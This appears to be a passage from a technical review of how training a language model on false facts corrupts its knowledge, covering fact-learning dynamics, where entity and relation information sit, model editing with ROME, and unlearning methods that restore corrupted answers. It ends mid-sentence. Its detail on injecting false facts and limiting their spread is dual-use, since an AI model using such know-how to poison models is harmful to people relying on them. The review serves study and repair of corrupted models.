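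The imbalance between subjects and relations explains the order of learning. When every combination is equally common, a relation appears in one of every R examples but a subject in only one of every S, so with many more subjects than relations the model gets far more practice on each relation. In a simulation with 16 subjects, four relations and eight answers per relation, the loss stalled at log 8, the value for guessing evenly among the eight answers. The proof would have required 128 subjects, so the stage can also occur when its conditions do not hold. (Nichani and colleagues note that it may look different without a large excess of subjects.)

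Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the same order in an eight-layer transformer trained on invented biographies. Its loss quickly fell to the level achievable by predicting from how common each birthplace or employer is, without any information about individuals. The loss then stayed on a plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, before the model began to learn who was born where. Early in training, the model's attention gave more weight to the words that indicate the attribute than to the person's name. When the researchers supplied a new model with attention patterns from one that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared.

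These studies examine learning from scratch, whereas the model in *RESTOR* already knew many of the people. But the same reasoning suggests that leakage would begin as a change in how often the model gives each answer, because a model can learn that musicians are common in the false passages sooner than it can learn which people are described as musicians.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained their model on new people after it had learned the first group. Recall of the old facts collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, and the model forgot more when there were more new people. Training on a subset of the original people caused no such forgetting, so further training alone did not cause the collapse.

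The model's attention patterns stayed remarkably stable, contrary to their initial suspicion that the new people had disrupted them, and a small network without attention layers reproduced the main results. Palit and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by resetting groups of weights in a transformer without feed-forward layers. Resetting the attention weights that determine what information is passed on removed 84% of the common shift, while resetting those that determine where the model attends removed 11%. Dang and colleagues, by contrast, found that their model attended less to people's names as it forgot. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on questions, so the mechanism may depend on how the model is trained, but no experiment has compared the two settings directly.

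### A prediction: shuffled false answers should leak less

If leakage comes mainly from a change in the answer distribution, false facts that don't change that distribution should cause less leakage. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these four papers tests it on false facts about known people.

Suppose a model knows that, of 100 targeted people, 50 are politicians and 50 are writers. One set of false passages calls them all musicians. A second set, with the same wording, calls every politician a writer and every writer a politician. Both sets contain 100 false statements about the same people, but the average push q − p̄ is very different:

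| Answer | All called musicians | Occupations exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | −0.5 | 0 |
| Writer | −0.5 | 0 |
| Musician | +1.0 | 0 |

Training on the first set should make the model more likely to call untargeted people musicians. In the second set, the pushes towards "writer" and "politician" cancel when averaged, so the model should keep more of its correct answers about untargeted people.

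Shuffling should reduce leakage but probably not eliminate it. The model confidently contradicts every false statement in both sets, and in the memory that Palit and colleagues study, this alone can move the hidden states together, though it favours no particular answer. Interference between similar people would also remain. If leakage stayed just as high after shuffling and was worst for people who resemble the targeted ones, that would support Kaplan and colleagues' account. If it stayed high regardless of similarity, the model might have learned that its usual answers about occupations are unreliable, or lost some general ability.

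To run the test with real facts, researchers could shuffle the true answers within each relation so that each person gets a false one. This doesn't work if more than half of the people share an answer, as they might with US citizenship, because there are then too few other answers to give them. The two sets of false answers should also be about equally improbable under the model before training, since Sun and colleagues found that improbable answers spread more.

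A model may take longer to learn shuffled answers because it has to learn them one person at a time, so a single test at the end of training could compare models at different stages of damage. Researchers should test the model on facts about the untargeted people throughout training and record how many of the false facts it has learned at each point.

A first check needs no new training, because the passages from *RESTOR* are public. One could count how often each false answer occurs for each relation and compare these counts with those of the true answers for the same people. If the two distributions are nearly the same, a change in the answer distribution is unlikely to explain much of the leakage.

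## Inside the network: where entity and relation information sit, and what single-fact edits change

In an associative memory, each question has a single key that combines the entity and the relation. But a language model processes the two at different positions in a sentence and partly in different layers. Training on false data could therefore corrupt the information the model retrieves about one person, or the steps that select an occupation from the information it retrieves about anyone. Researchers have studied both retrieval and selection by switching off, replacing or rewriting parts of trained models.

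### From a name to an answer

Given the prompt "The occupation of Marie Curie is", the model has a hidden state at every token and predicts the next word from the state at the last token, "is". Any information about Curie has to reach "is" through the attention layers.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced this route in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model completed correctly. When they blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name in several neighbouring middle or upper layers at once, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about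 the subject, regardless of their order in the sentence.

The model builds up information about the subject at the last token of the name. Geva and colleagues showed this by converting the hidden state at that token into a ranking of words. For "Iron Man", the top words included Marvel, Ultron and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were distinctive words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This information comes mainly from the early feed-forward layers. Switching off ten of them in a row at that position reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

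The last position then uses the relation to select one attribute. For 68% of the facts in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the answer as its top word. The same answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word.

Entity-level and relation-level damage might come from different parts of this pathway. If training damages only the enrichment of Curie's name, the model may get several facts about her wrong. If it damages how the last position represents "occupation", or how attention responds to that representation, the model may get everyone's occupation wrong.

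But the division is incomplete, because the same early feed-forward layers enrich every name. The attention layers also contain facts. Among cases where attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) already linked part of the subject's name to the answer in 30% of cases for GPT-2 and 39% for GPT-J. The heads that did this most often contained hundreds of such links. Training that changes one of these heads to give Mandela a new occupation could therefore disturb facts about many other people, and not necessarily their occupations.

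### Evidence that models look facts up by entity

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the hidden states that matter most for recalling a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and the second adds random noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. The third repeats the noisy run but restores one hidden state to its value from the normal run. If this makes the correct answer much more probable again, that state must carry important information.

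Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network receive a representation of the subject and output the properties the model has memorised about it.

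The method favours this conclusion to some extent, since it adds noise to the subject and so finds the states that carry information about the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore tested it by rewriting facts. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats one feed-forward weight matrix W as an associative memory and changes it to

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

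Here k_* is the key for the subject, and v_* is an output that makes the model give the new answer. C records how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k_* gives exactly v_*, so the edit always takes effect for the chosen key. For any other key k, the output moves by

$$\Delta h=\Lambda\,(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k).$$

The ROME edit resembles the gradient update in Palit and colleagues' associative memory, except that it includes C⁻¹, which gives little weight to directions that many keys share. If the keys had the form Palit and colleagues assume, with α = 0.3 and 1,000 dimensions, a gradient step on one fact would move every other fact about 30% as far. The ROME edit would move another fact about 0.1% as far through the shared direction, plus or minus about 3% from chance overlaps between the keys' individual parts. Neither paper includes this calculation, and real keys are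 less regular, but it shows how an edit can avoid most of the shift that a gradient step causes in all other facts.

The key also contains nothing specific to the relation, because Meng and colleagues compute it at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over 50 random openings. An edit to Pierre Curie's field of work therefore changes the layer's output for his name whether the question is about his work or his birthplace. To limit side effects, they choose v_* so that the model continues the phrase "Pierre Curie is a" much as before, but nothing in the procedure specifically protects his birthplace. ROME could therefore damage other facts about the person it edits even if it leaves facts about other people intact.

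The relation enters the edit through v_*, which has to make the model give the intended answer to the intended question. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) reports that the edited relation can be inferred from the edited weight matrix. So even an update that selects its target by entity is partly specific to a relation.

### Evidence that entities share machinery for each relation

If a model handles a relation in the same way for everyone, one simple rule might turn any person's hidden state into the answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested the rule

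$$\mathrm{LRE}(s)=\beta W_r s+b_r,$$

where s is the enriched state of the subject. The matrix W_r and the vector b_r are the same for every subject with relation r, and the constant β corrects the scale. They estimated W_r from eight examples by measuring how small changes to the subject's state changed the model's final state. Then they applied the rule to new subjects and checked how often its first predicted token matched the model's own.

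They tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model completed correctly. For 48% of the relations, the rule reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. In reverse, the rule could calculate how to change the state for Miles Davis so that the model would say he played the guitar. But it failed for some relations that the model could complete, such as who runs a company. The rule worked much worse on the raw embedding of the name, before any enrichment.

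For the relations where the rule works, false training could plausibly corrupt it for everyone at once. But W_r approximates what many layers do together, and the model does not store it as a matrix. Other relations use the same layers, so a change that distorts the rule for occupations could also distort the one for birthplaces.

More recent work places more of the structure in the subject's state. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) fitted a separate linear probe for each relation and tested it on held-out subjects. The probes recovered a representation of the answer that Hernandez and colleagues had not found to be linearly encoded, and they worked much better in the middle and late layers than on the input embeddings. A probe shows that information is present but not that the model uses it. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) hypothesizes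 that a relation follows a simple rule to the extent that enrichment makes its attribute prominent in the subject's state. If so, a relation could stop following its rule because enrichment had weakened, even though the later steps still worked.

Researchers could locate the damage in a corrupted model by swapping in hidden states from the original model. For an untargeted person whose occupation the corrupted model gets wrong, they would replace the state at the end of the name with the original model's state. If this restores the right answer, the fault lies in the enrichment of the name. If the model still answers wrongly, the fault probably lies in how it reads the relation or extracts the answer. A shift shared across people would complicate the result, because the original state lacks the shift and could restore the answer even if the corrupted model still held everything specific to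 that person.

### Switching off the neurons for one relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the entity. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 on 12 relations with at least 300 facts each, such as occupation, father, company headquarters and a star's constellation. For each relation, they compared prompts about it that the model answered correctly with prompts about other relations. They scored every feed-forward neuron by how well its activity distinguished the two groups and selected the top 3,000, or about 0.4% of those in the smaller model.

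They then set the outputs of these neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 held-back facts per relation, which had the same relation but different subjects. Accuracy fell notably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons concern the relation and not the entities.

The number of neurons that mattered varied widely by relation. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%. On occupation, the relation in many of *RESTOR*'s examples, the smaller model still got about 20% right after losing 50,000 neurons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a relation with fewer possible answers depends on fewer neurons.

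The neurons also work together. The researchers took 103 prompts that the smaller model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons switched off but not with 3,000. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of them, so most of the failures required switching off both groups. Facts that the models still got right with 3,000 neurons off also tended to be more common in a large body of web text, though the difference was statistically significant only for the larger model. Damage to shared neurons may therefore reduce accuracy most for obscure people.

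Different relations often share neurons. In the smaller model, the sets for occupation and sporting position share 297 neurons, whereas two random sets of 3,000 would share about 11. The sets for mother and father share 2,053, but the questions about those two relations have many subjects in common.

On average, switching off one relation's neurons had little effect on other relations until the number of neurons reached 3,000 to 10,000, but the effect varied between pairs of relations. Switching off the neurons for which sport someone plays also hurt answers about their position, but not the other way round. Switching off the neurons for constellations hurt answers about which continent a landmark is on. Sometimes accuracy on another relation improved. These effects differed between the two models.

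This is the best evidence here that relation-level damage is possible, since a small change to the right neurons harms facts about people who were not used to select those neurons. Some of the damage would also reach related relations, so the result would not exactly match the relation-level row of the audit. A researcher who corrupts occupations should therefore not use sporting position as the uncorrupted comparison.

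Some of the neurons may respond to wording or to a type of entity. Liu and colleagues' prompts for each relation followed a template, and Dang and colleagues found that much apparent relation-level damage depended on how a question was phrased. The neurons Liu and colleagues found with English prompts also mattered for most relations in German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese, which partly addresses the concern about wording. The neurons for the relation between a company and its chief executive overlapped noticeably with those for the concept of a company, though most neurons belonged to only a relation or only a concept.

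The researchers also did no training. They only switched neurons off, which shows that the model depends on these neurons but not whether training on false statements about occupations would change them. One test would be to reset only the occupation neurons in a corrupted model to their original weights. If that restored the occupations of untargeted people but not other lost facts, it would strongly support the relation-level explanation.

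### Editing the same fact from two sides

*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared editing a fact by asking for the object with editing it by asking for the relation. If a fact were a single stored item, the choice should not matter. The usual prompt gives the subject and relation, as in "What is the twin city of Lyon? It is". The alternative gives both entities, as in "The relation between Lyon and Manila is", and the model has to supply "twin city".

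The table shows ROME's results on GPT-2 XL. An edit succeeds if the new version of the fact becomes more probable than the old one, and the lead is the average difference between their probabilities, in percentage points.

| Prompt used for the edit | Success when asked for the object | Lead | Success when asked for the relation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the object | 99.9% | 97.9 | 96.1% | 0.17 |
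| Asks for the relation | 27.9% | −3.7 | 99.99% | 86.7 |

After an edit through the relation, the model named the new relation almost every time but still usually preferred the old object. It preferred the new object 27.9% of the time, barely above the 22.2% that Meng and colleagues measured on the same kind of question with no edit.

Edits through the object had a much higher success rate, 96.1%, but the lead was only 0.17 points, so the probabilities hardly differed. Another editing method made only 30% of its intended changes to the object and still scored 83% on the relation prompts. The success rate on those prompts is therefore a poor measure of whether an edit has carried over.

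In a later paper, *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) conclude that models store entity and relation knowledge separately. They also repeated causal tracing with noise on the relation words instead of the subject, and found that attention layers and higher feed-forward layers mattered more. This fits the pathway Geva and colleagues described, in which attention carries relation information to the last position.

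Separate storage could explain the editing results, but so could a failure to connect the two prompts, which require different kinds of word as answers. Meng and colleagues found something similar without changing the relation. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the reversed sentence, which begins with the landmark in Seattle, require separate edits. The experiments by Wei and colleagues therefore show that an edit can be specific to a form of question, but not that a model has one store for people and another for occupations.

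### Can an edit spare other people?

CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts built by Meng and colleagues, includes a test for leakage. Each edit comes with neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects that share the same original answer for the same relation. If the edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, a neighbourhood prompt might be about the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the model still gives the true answer a higher probability than the injected one.

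They made one edit at a time. The table also gives scores for rewordings of the edited question. A high score means the model applies the new fact beyond the exact sentence it learned.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, neighbours | GPT-2 XL, rewordings | GPT-J, neighbours | GPT-J, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.1% | 24.7% | 83.0% | 18.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 40.4% | 87.9% | 10.3% | 96.6% |
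| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 70.3% | 48.7% | 78.6% | 47.9% |
| ROME | 75.4% | 96.4% | 78.9% | 99.1% |

All three methods made the false answer to the original question more probable than the true one in at least 99% of cases. After plain fine-tuning, GPT-J also gave the false answer a higher probability for about nine in ten neighbours, while ROME reduced the share of neighbours for which the true answer was more probable by only about 4 points. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far each weight could move protected the neighbours nearly as well, but the model then often failed to apply the new fact when the question was reworded.

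The same false facts can therefore cause a great deal of leakage or very little in the same model, depending on how the weights change. This is strong evidence that a model can learn a false occupation for one person without damaging its knowledge of occupations in general.

Plain fine-tuning on one fact is also close to the worst case for a common shift, because every training example has the same answer. *RESTOR* used many people and answers, which should weaken this effect, but its ordinary training had nothing like C⁻¹ to protect other entities.

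Comparison with another test suggests that the damage from plain fine-tuning was not simply global. Using zsRE, an older set of questions, Meng and colleagues edited one fact and then asked about another chosen at random. Plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy on these unrelated facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%. They warn that this score detects damage poorly, because errors are most likely to appear among related subjects. The two tests also use different edits and measures, so the sizes of their effects are not comparable. Still, we would expect this contrast if an injected answer spreads mainly to questions where it was already plausible.

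### What the neighbourhood test can miss

The neighbourhood score compares only two answers. Suppose that before an edit, the model gives "physics" a 30% probability as Millikan's field and "medicine" 1%. Afterwards, it gives "physics" 4%, "medicine" 3% and "chemistry" 50% (invented figures). The model now gets his field wrong, but the score shows no damage because "physics" is still more likely than "medicine". A neighbourhood score could therefore have missed much of the loss in *RESTOR*, where the model apparently learned few of the false answers.

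All the neighbours also share the edited fact's original answer, so the test includes other physicists but not chemists or painters, whose answers might be more or less vulnerable. It also omits Pierre Curie's birthplace. In the audit's terms, it covers part of the column for untargeted entities and corrupted relations. ROME's good score there does not rule out the entity-level damage that its choice of key makes possible.

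ROME's success is also weaker evidence of where facts are stored than it first seemed. For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared the causal tracing results with the success of edits in GPT-J. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its change, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last. Results were similar when they measured success by the effect on neighbours, and when they tried to erase facts instead of replacing them.

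Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has gathered in other layers. The original fact may then still be in the weights, along with a new signal that responds to one person's name. If false training works the same way, some of the true answers could remain in the weights after the model learns the false ones.

This weakens the case that models store facts by entity in the middle feed-forward layers. It doesn't weaken the argument that an edit can be specific to an entity, which requires only that some change to the weights alters the answer about Pierre Curie and leaves the answers about most other physicists unchanged, wherever the original fact was stored. Ordinary training may not find such a change.

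### From one edit to thousands

ROME's small effect on neighbours was also measured after a single edit. GPT-2 XL lost 2.7 points, which would add up to a large loss if every further edit had a similar effect.

The memory model gives a rough estimate of how edits could add up. With 1,000 dimensions and α = 0.3, chance overlaps cause each edit to move another fact in a random direction, about 3% as far as it moves its target. Over 250 edits, about the number of false facts in the main *RESTOR* dataset, these random movements partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits and reaches 0.03 × √250 ≈ 0.5 times the distance one edit moves its target. The shared part, at 0.1% per edit, would add another 0.25 if all the edits pushed the same way. An untargeted fact could then move about half as far as a single edit moves its target, even though each edit alone barely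 moves it. This estimate ignores any correction that later edits make, and real keys overlap less randomly than the model assumes.

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studied larger numbers of changes. The researchers applied AlphaEdit, a newer editing method, to models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using 1 to 10,000 training samples. They arranged facts from economics, physics, history and biology in a hierarchy from broad concepts to specific instances. After editing, they tested the edited facts and related ones with four-option questions.

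Editing tended to change related facts that should have stayed the same. When the researchers sorted the failures on open-ended questions, they recorded these unwanted changes at 35% for editing and a decline on unrelated tasks at 18%. The six categories for editing add up to 130%, so they must overlap. It is unclear where the unwanted changes are worst, because the researchers report in their summary that they occur especially for broader concepts, but in their detailed results that they occur especially at the lower levels of the hierarchy.

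Training on more samples made the edits less consistent. Accuracy on the direct questions levelled off or fell, and the models kept giving the old answers when the questions were reversed. For example, a model could name a country's new capital but still link the old capital to that country when asked in reverse.

Luo and colleagues also tried LoRA, the method used in *RESTOR*, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy on exam questions from unrelated subjects fell only from 63.0% with one sample to 61.6% with 1,000. On questions from the edited subject, it dropped as low as 12.5%. However, even AlphaEdit's 25% with ten samples is no better than guessing among four options. The damage was again greater on questions close to the training data, but "close" here means from the same school subject.

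These results show that it becomes harder to leave related facts intact as edits accumulate, but they don't show which related facts are damaged. The hierarchy groups facts by how general their concepts are, so a related fact may share an entity with the edited one, a relation, or neither. The edits could therefore be spreading too far by entity, by relation, or by both.

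## What unlearning experiments reveal about the damage

If a model returns to its old answers after training on texts that never contained them, those answers must have survived somewhere in its weights. Unlearning can therefore show what kind of damage false data did, as well as repair it. It could also show how widely the damage is shared, because if unlearning false facts about some people also restored answers about others, a single change had probably damaged both. Rezaei and colleagues tested whether the old answers survive, but not whether the repair extends to other people. Several other studies are relevant to that second question.

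### Three ways to unlearn a passage

Rezaei and colleagues applied each unlearning method to a corrupted model. The forget set was the passages that had corrupted the model, and the retain set was general web text, chosen so that it would not teach the model anything about the 50 people. Each method minimises a forget loss on the passages plus λ times the ordinary next-token loss on the web text. In the formulas below, P_θ is the model's probabilities during unlearning, P_c is those of the corrupted model it started from, and T is the number of tokens in a passage.

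Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by making every token of the passage less likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

A logarithm has no lower limit, so the method keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the false statement.

KL-divergence unlearning moves the model's predictions as far as possible from those of the corrupted model:

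$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<i}) \,\|\, P_c(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big).$$

This formula does not include the actual next word. The passage only supplies contexts, and the loss pushes the model away from everything the corrupted model predicted in them, including its correct predictions. The loss does not favour the original answers over different wrong ones.

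Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats the passage as an example of a response to avoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta T}\sum_i \log\left(1 + r_i^{\beta}\right), \qquad r_i = \frac{P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{P_c(x_i \mid x_{<i})},$$

where β is a positive constant. For each token, its gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so this factor is also 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 once a token is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. NPO therefore almost stops pushing against a word that the model has largely given up.

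(The paper's general formula puts a minus sign before the forget loss. That would suit the KL method if its loss were written without the minus sign above, but it would make the other two methods train the model further on the false passages, so it is presumably a slip.)

The researchers chose λ and the other settings by testing the results on 100 facts about the same 50 people. They therefore used correct answers to help decide how long and how hard to train, but not in the training itself.

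### How many answers come back

The clean model answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. As before, k sets how many true facts about other things each passage contained.

| k | Corrupted model | After gradient ascent | After KL | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 62.10% | 63.12% |
| 1 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 45.16% | 64.92% |
| 2 | 49.35% | 32.73% | 41.80% | 62.80% |
| 3 | 50.36% | 34.85% | 47.52% | 63.95% |
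| 4 | 45.72% | 35.29% | 41.95% | 63.41% |
| 5 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 44.65% | 63.91% |

NPO brought every model, even the most heavily damaged ones, back to within about 3 points of the clean model. Gradient ascent made every model worse, and KL helped very little or not at all.

For k = 4, Rezaei and colleagues also looked at the lost facts, which the clean model got right and the corrupted model got wrong.

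| Method | Right answer restored | Different wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.40% | 20.21% | 6.38% |
| KL | 39.23% | 49.72% | 11.05% |
| Gradient ascent | 21.28% | 66.31% | 12.41% |

All three methods removed most of the wrong answers, but only NPO usually replaced them with the right ones. Gradient ascent and KL also spoiled 32% and 26% of the answers that had survived the corruption, compared with 4% for NPO. Gradient ascent lowered the probability of the corrupted answers, but it raised the probability of other plausible answers instead of the original ones.

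The accuracy figures overstate how well NPO worked. At k = 4, it recovered 88% of the lost accuracy but only 73% of the lost facts. If both figures are right, at least 4.6 of its 63.41 accuracy points must come from questions the clean model had answered wrongly, and those points should not count as restorative unlearning.

Whether the other two methods fail depends on the texts used to corrupt the model. When the researchers used passages they had asked GPT-4 to write in a different way, gradient ascent raised accuracy by 6 to 13 points and KL raised it by 9 to 18, though NPO still did best. NPO's success also varies. It raised the corrupted Mistral 7B's accuracy only from 35.03% to 42.47%, less than halfway back to the original 51.95%.

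### Why the old facts were probably hidden

The forget set contained false statements about the 50 people, and the retain set contained nothing intended to correct them. If the model had lost Mandela's occupation, it could not have learned it again from passages that gave him the wrong one. Most of the restored answers must therefore have come from the model's weights, which suggests that the corruption had hidden the correct answers without erasing them.

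However, the setup made this outcome likely. Because LoRA leaves the original weights untouched, deleting the added matrices would have restored the clean model exactly. Rezaei and colleagues used a similar LoRA configuration for corruption and unlearning so that both would change the same weights. The experiment shows that the false passages are enough to reverse the damage, which is useful to someone who no longer has the original model. It does not show that facts would survive equally well if the false data had changed all the weights or had been part of pretraining.

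Longer corruption may also have destroyed some facts. In a separate series at k = 4, accuracy after NPO was 61.99% with three epochs of corruption, 61.01% with five, 60.20% with eight and 58.86% with ten. This decline would fit the gradual loss of individual facts that Palit and colleagues describe alongside the shared shift, although a 3-point drop on about 1,000 questions could be chance.

Unlearning also restored facts that the passages had not contradicted. The smallest number of lost facts that fits the percentages for NPO and gradient ascent is 282, of which NPO restored 207. (The KL percentages do not fit this number, so they probably come from a different set of questions.) The passages contradicted only about 250 facts, and if those were a random selection, the clean model knew about 165 of them. Even if NPO restored all 165, it also restored at least 42 facts that no passage had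 contradicted. Some of these may be uncertain answers that changed by chance. If chance does not explain them all, unlearning one false statement about a person can restore other facts about the same person, or about the other 49 people.

A further test helps show whether the true sentences in the passages did harm of their own. Rezaei and colleagues took the models corrupted with k = 1 to 5 and unlearned only the k = 0 passages, which contain the same false facts without the added, unrelated true sentences. NPO still reached 60.48–62.45%. KL reached 57.67–61.46%, far above its results with the full passages, so the true sentences had caused much of its failure.

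At k = 4, unlearning passages without the true sentences about countries and landmarks raised NPO's accuracy by 14.76 points, although training on the k = 0 passages alone had lowered the model's accuracy by only 4.38. If the true sentences had separately done most of the damage, most of it should have remained. They may instead have made the false facts more damaging, as the researchers suggest. But unlearning any text about these people might also undo a change that the true sentences had helped to cause. Unlearning only the true sentences would be the natural comparison.

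### Do relations recover, or only confident answers?

The share of lost facts that NPO restored rose with the clean model's accuracy on each relation, and the other two methods showed the same trend. NPO restored a high share for country of citizenship and languages spoken, where the clean model's accuracy was high. It mostly removed the corrupted answer without restoring the right one for cause of death and awards received, where accuracy had been low.

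Whether a fact comes back seems to depend on its relation, which is consistent with relation-level corruption. But the same pattern would appear if the damage had nothing to do with relations and confident answers were easier to restore. Citizenship would then recover because the model assigned high probability to its answers about most people's citizenship.

Part of the pattern may even come from the scoring. A fact counts as known if at least two of three sampled answers are right. If the clean model gives the right answer with probability p each time, the chance of passing is

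$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If unlearning restored the clean model perfectly, a fact with p = 0.95 would pass the test again 99% of the time, but a fact with p = 0.5 would pass only half the time. Relations with many uncertain answers would therefore appear to recover poorly even though nothing was missing. For the same reason, 73.40% may understate how much NPO restored. Retesting the clean model with new random samples would measure this effect.

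Some relations are also easier to guess. A model can infer from Henryk Wieniawski's name that he was Polish, but not what he died of. If unlearning restored only the ability to guess from names, accuracy on citizenship and language would recover even for people whose individual facts were gone.

One could separate these explanations by comparing facts from different relations that the clean model knew with equal confidence. If recovery still differed between relations, confidence would not be the whole explanation. That difference would not prove that the damage had spread by relation, because some relations could be easier to repair however the damage arose. Testing for such spread would again require relations that the false passages did not misstate.

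### When nothing came back

In one experiment, none of the three methods worked. Rezaei and colleagues took 3,107 Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension, and replaced common names in them with those of five famous people. John and George became Quincy Jones, while Mary, Charles, James and several others became Bob Marley. In one resulting passage, the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau appears in *Dreamgirls* and *The Pink Panther*, films in which Beyoncé acted.

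Accuracy on facts about the five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86% after training on false data. After unlearning, it was 32.41% with gradient ascent, 28.39% with KL and 31.17% with NPO. With roughly 21 questions per person, each figure has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the differences between the methods are negligible, but the 36-point drop is not. The methods made the corrupted answers slightly less likely but did not make the original ones more likely.

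The name swaps in the SQuAD passages might have done a different kind of damage from the *RESTOR* passages, which give a person wrong values for particular relations. The swaps attach one name to the lives of many people, which could disturb what the model retrieves when it reads the name. Such entity-level damage might be harder to undo because the passages contain no consistent set of false facts to unlearn.

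This is only a guess, because the researchers report no results for untargeted people in this test. If accuracy about those people had also fallen to around 30%, the damage would extend far beyond the five names. The researchers also didn't train a model on the same passages with the original names, which would have shown how much harm came from training on this kind of text.

The failure does not prove that the facts were erased either, because the method may have failed to recover answers that survived. If this experiment used LoRA, as the main experiments did, the original weights still contained everything needed to answer the questions. Unlearning is conclusive only when it restores an answer that it was not given, since that answer must have survived.

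### Does removal spread beyond what it targets?

A repair that works on the named people could still leave errors about everyone else. In *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024) showed that it is hard to predict how far such an effect will spread. They taught Llama 2 7B a series of two-choice tasks, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers, a common way to make a model forget a skill.

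Training the model on random answers made its answers close to random on the training questions, but the effect on new questions varied by task. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, its answers to new questions also became close to random. On others, such as science questions and everyday physics, it still answered most new questions correctly. The spread of forgetting depended mostly on the task used for testing. For example, after training on random answers to science questions, the model could still answer other science questions, but its answers on the sentence task became close to random. Forgetting spread more when the model had been less confident and when its internal representations of the questions varied less, though both were weak predictors.

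The experiment tested skills rather than facts about entities, and because about half of the random answers were wrong, it tested corruption as much as removal. But it shows that damage is not always greatest on the material most like the training data. A simple classifier could still recover the correct answers from the model's internal states, so here too the training had hidden more of the model's ability than it had erased.

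Unlearning a fact in one question format can also fail to remove it in another. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) divided questions about the same scientific claims into two sets with different formats, such as multiple choice and true or false. They applied unlearning to one set and tested both. In OLMo-3-7B, a method that combines gradient ascent with training on a retain set lowered the share of exact answers from 94% to 58% on the targeted computer-science questions, but only from 89% to 88% on the other set.

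Unlearning did sometimes spread to other wordings of the claims. When Paul and colleagues applied NPO with a retain set to all the weights of a Llama model, unlearning one set of medical questions lowered accuracy from 72% to 27% on that set and from 56% to 15% on the other, which worded the claims differently. But it also damaged unrelated knowledge, lowering the model's score on MMLU, the general exam, from 65% to 47%.

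### Restoring some facts by retraining on others

In other studies, researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and test whether the rest return. If they do, a shared change was probably hiding them all.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, did this with Llama 3 8B. One of their datasets asked for the years of major events in the 20th century. They unlearned all the facts, retrained the model on the correct answers to 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. The year of one event says little about the year of another, so the model could not easily work out the held-back answers from the retraining data. They measured

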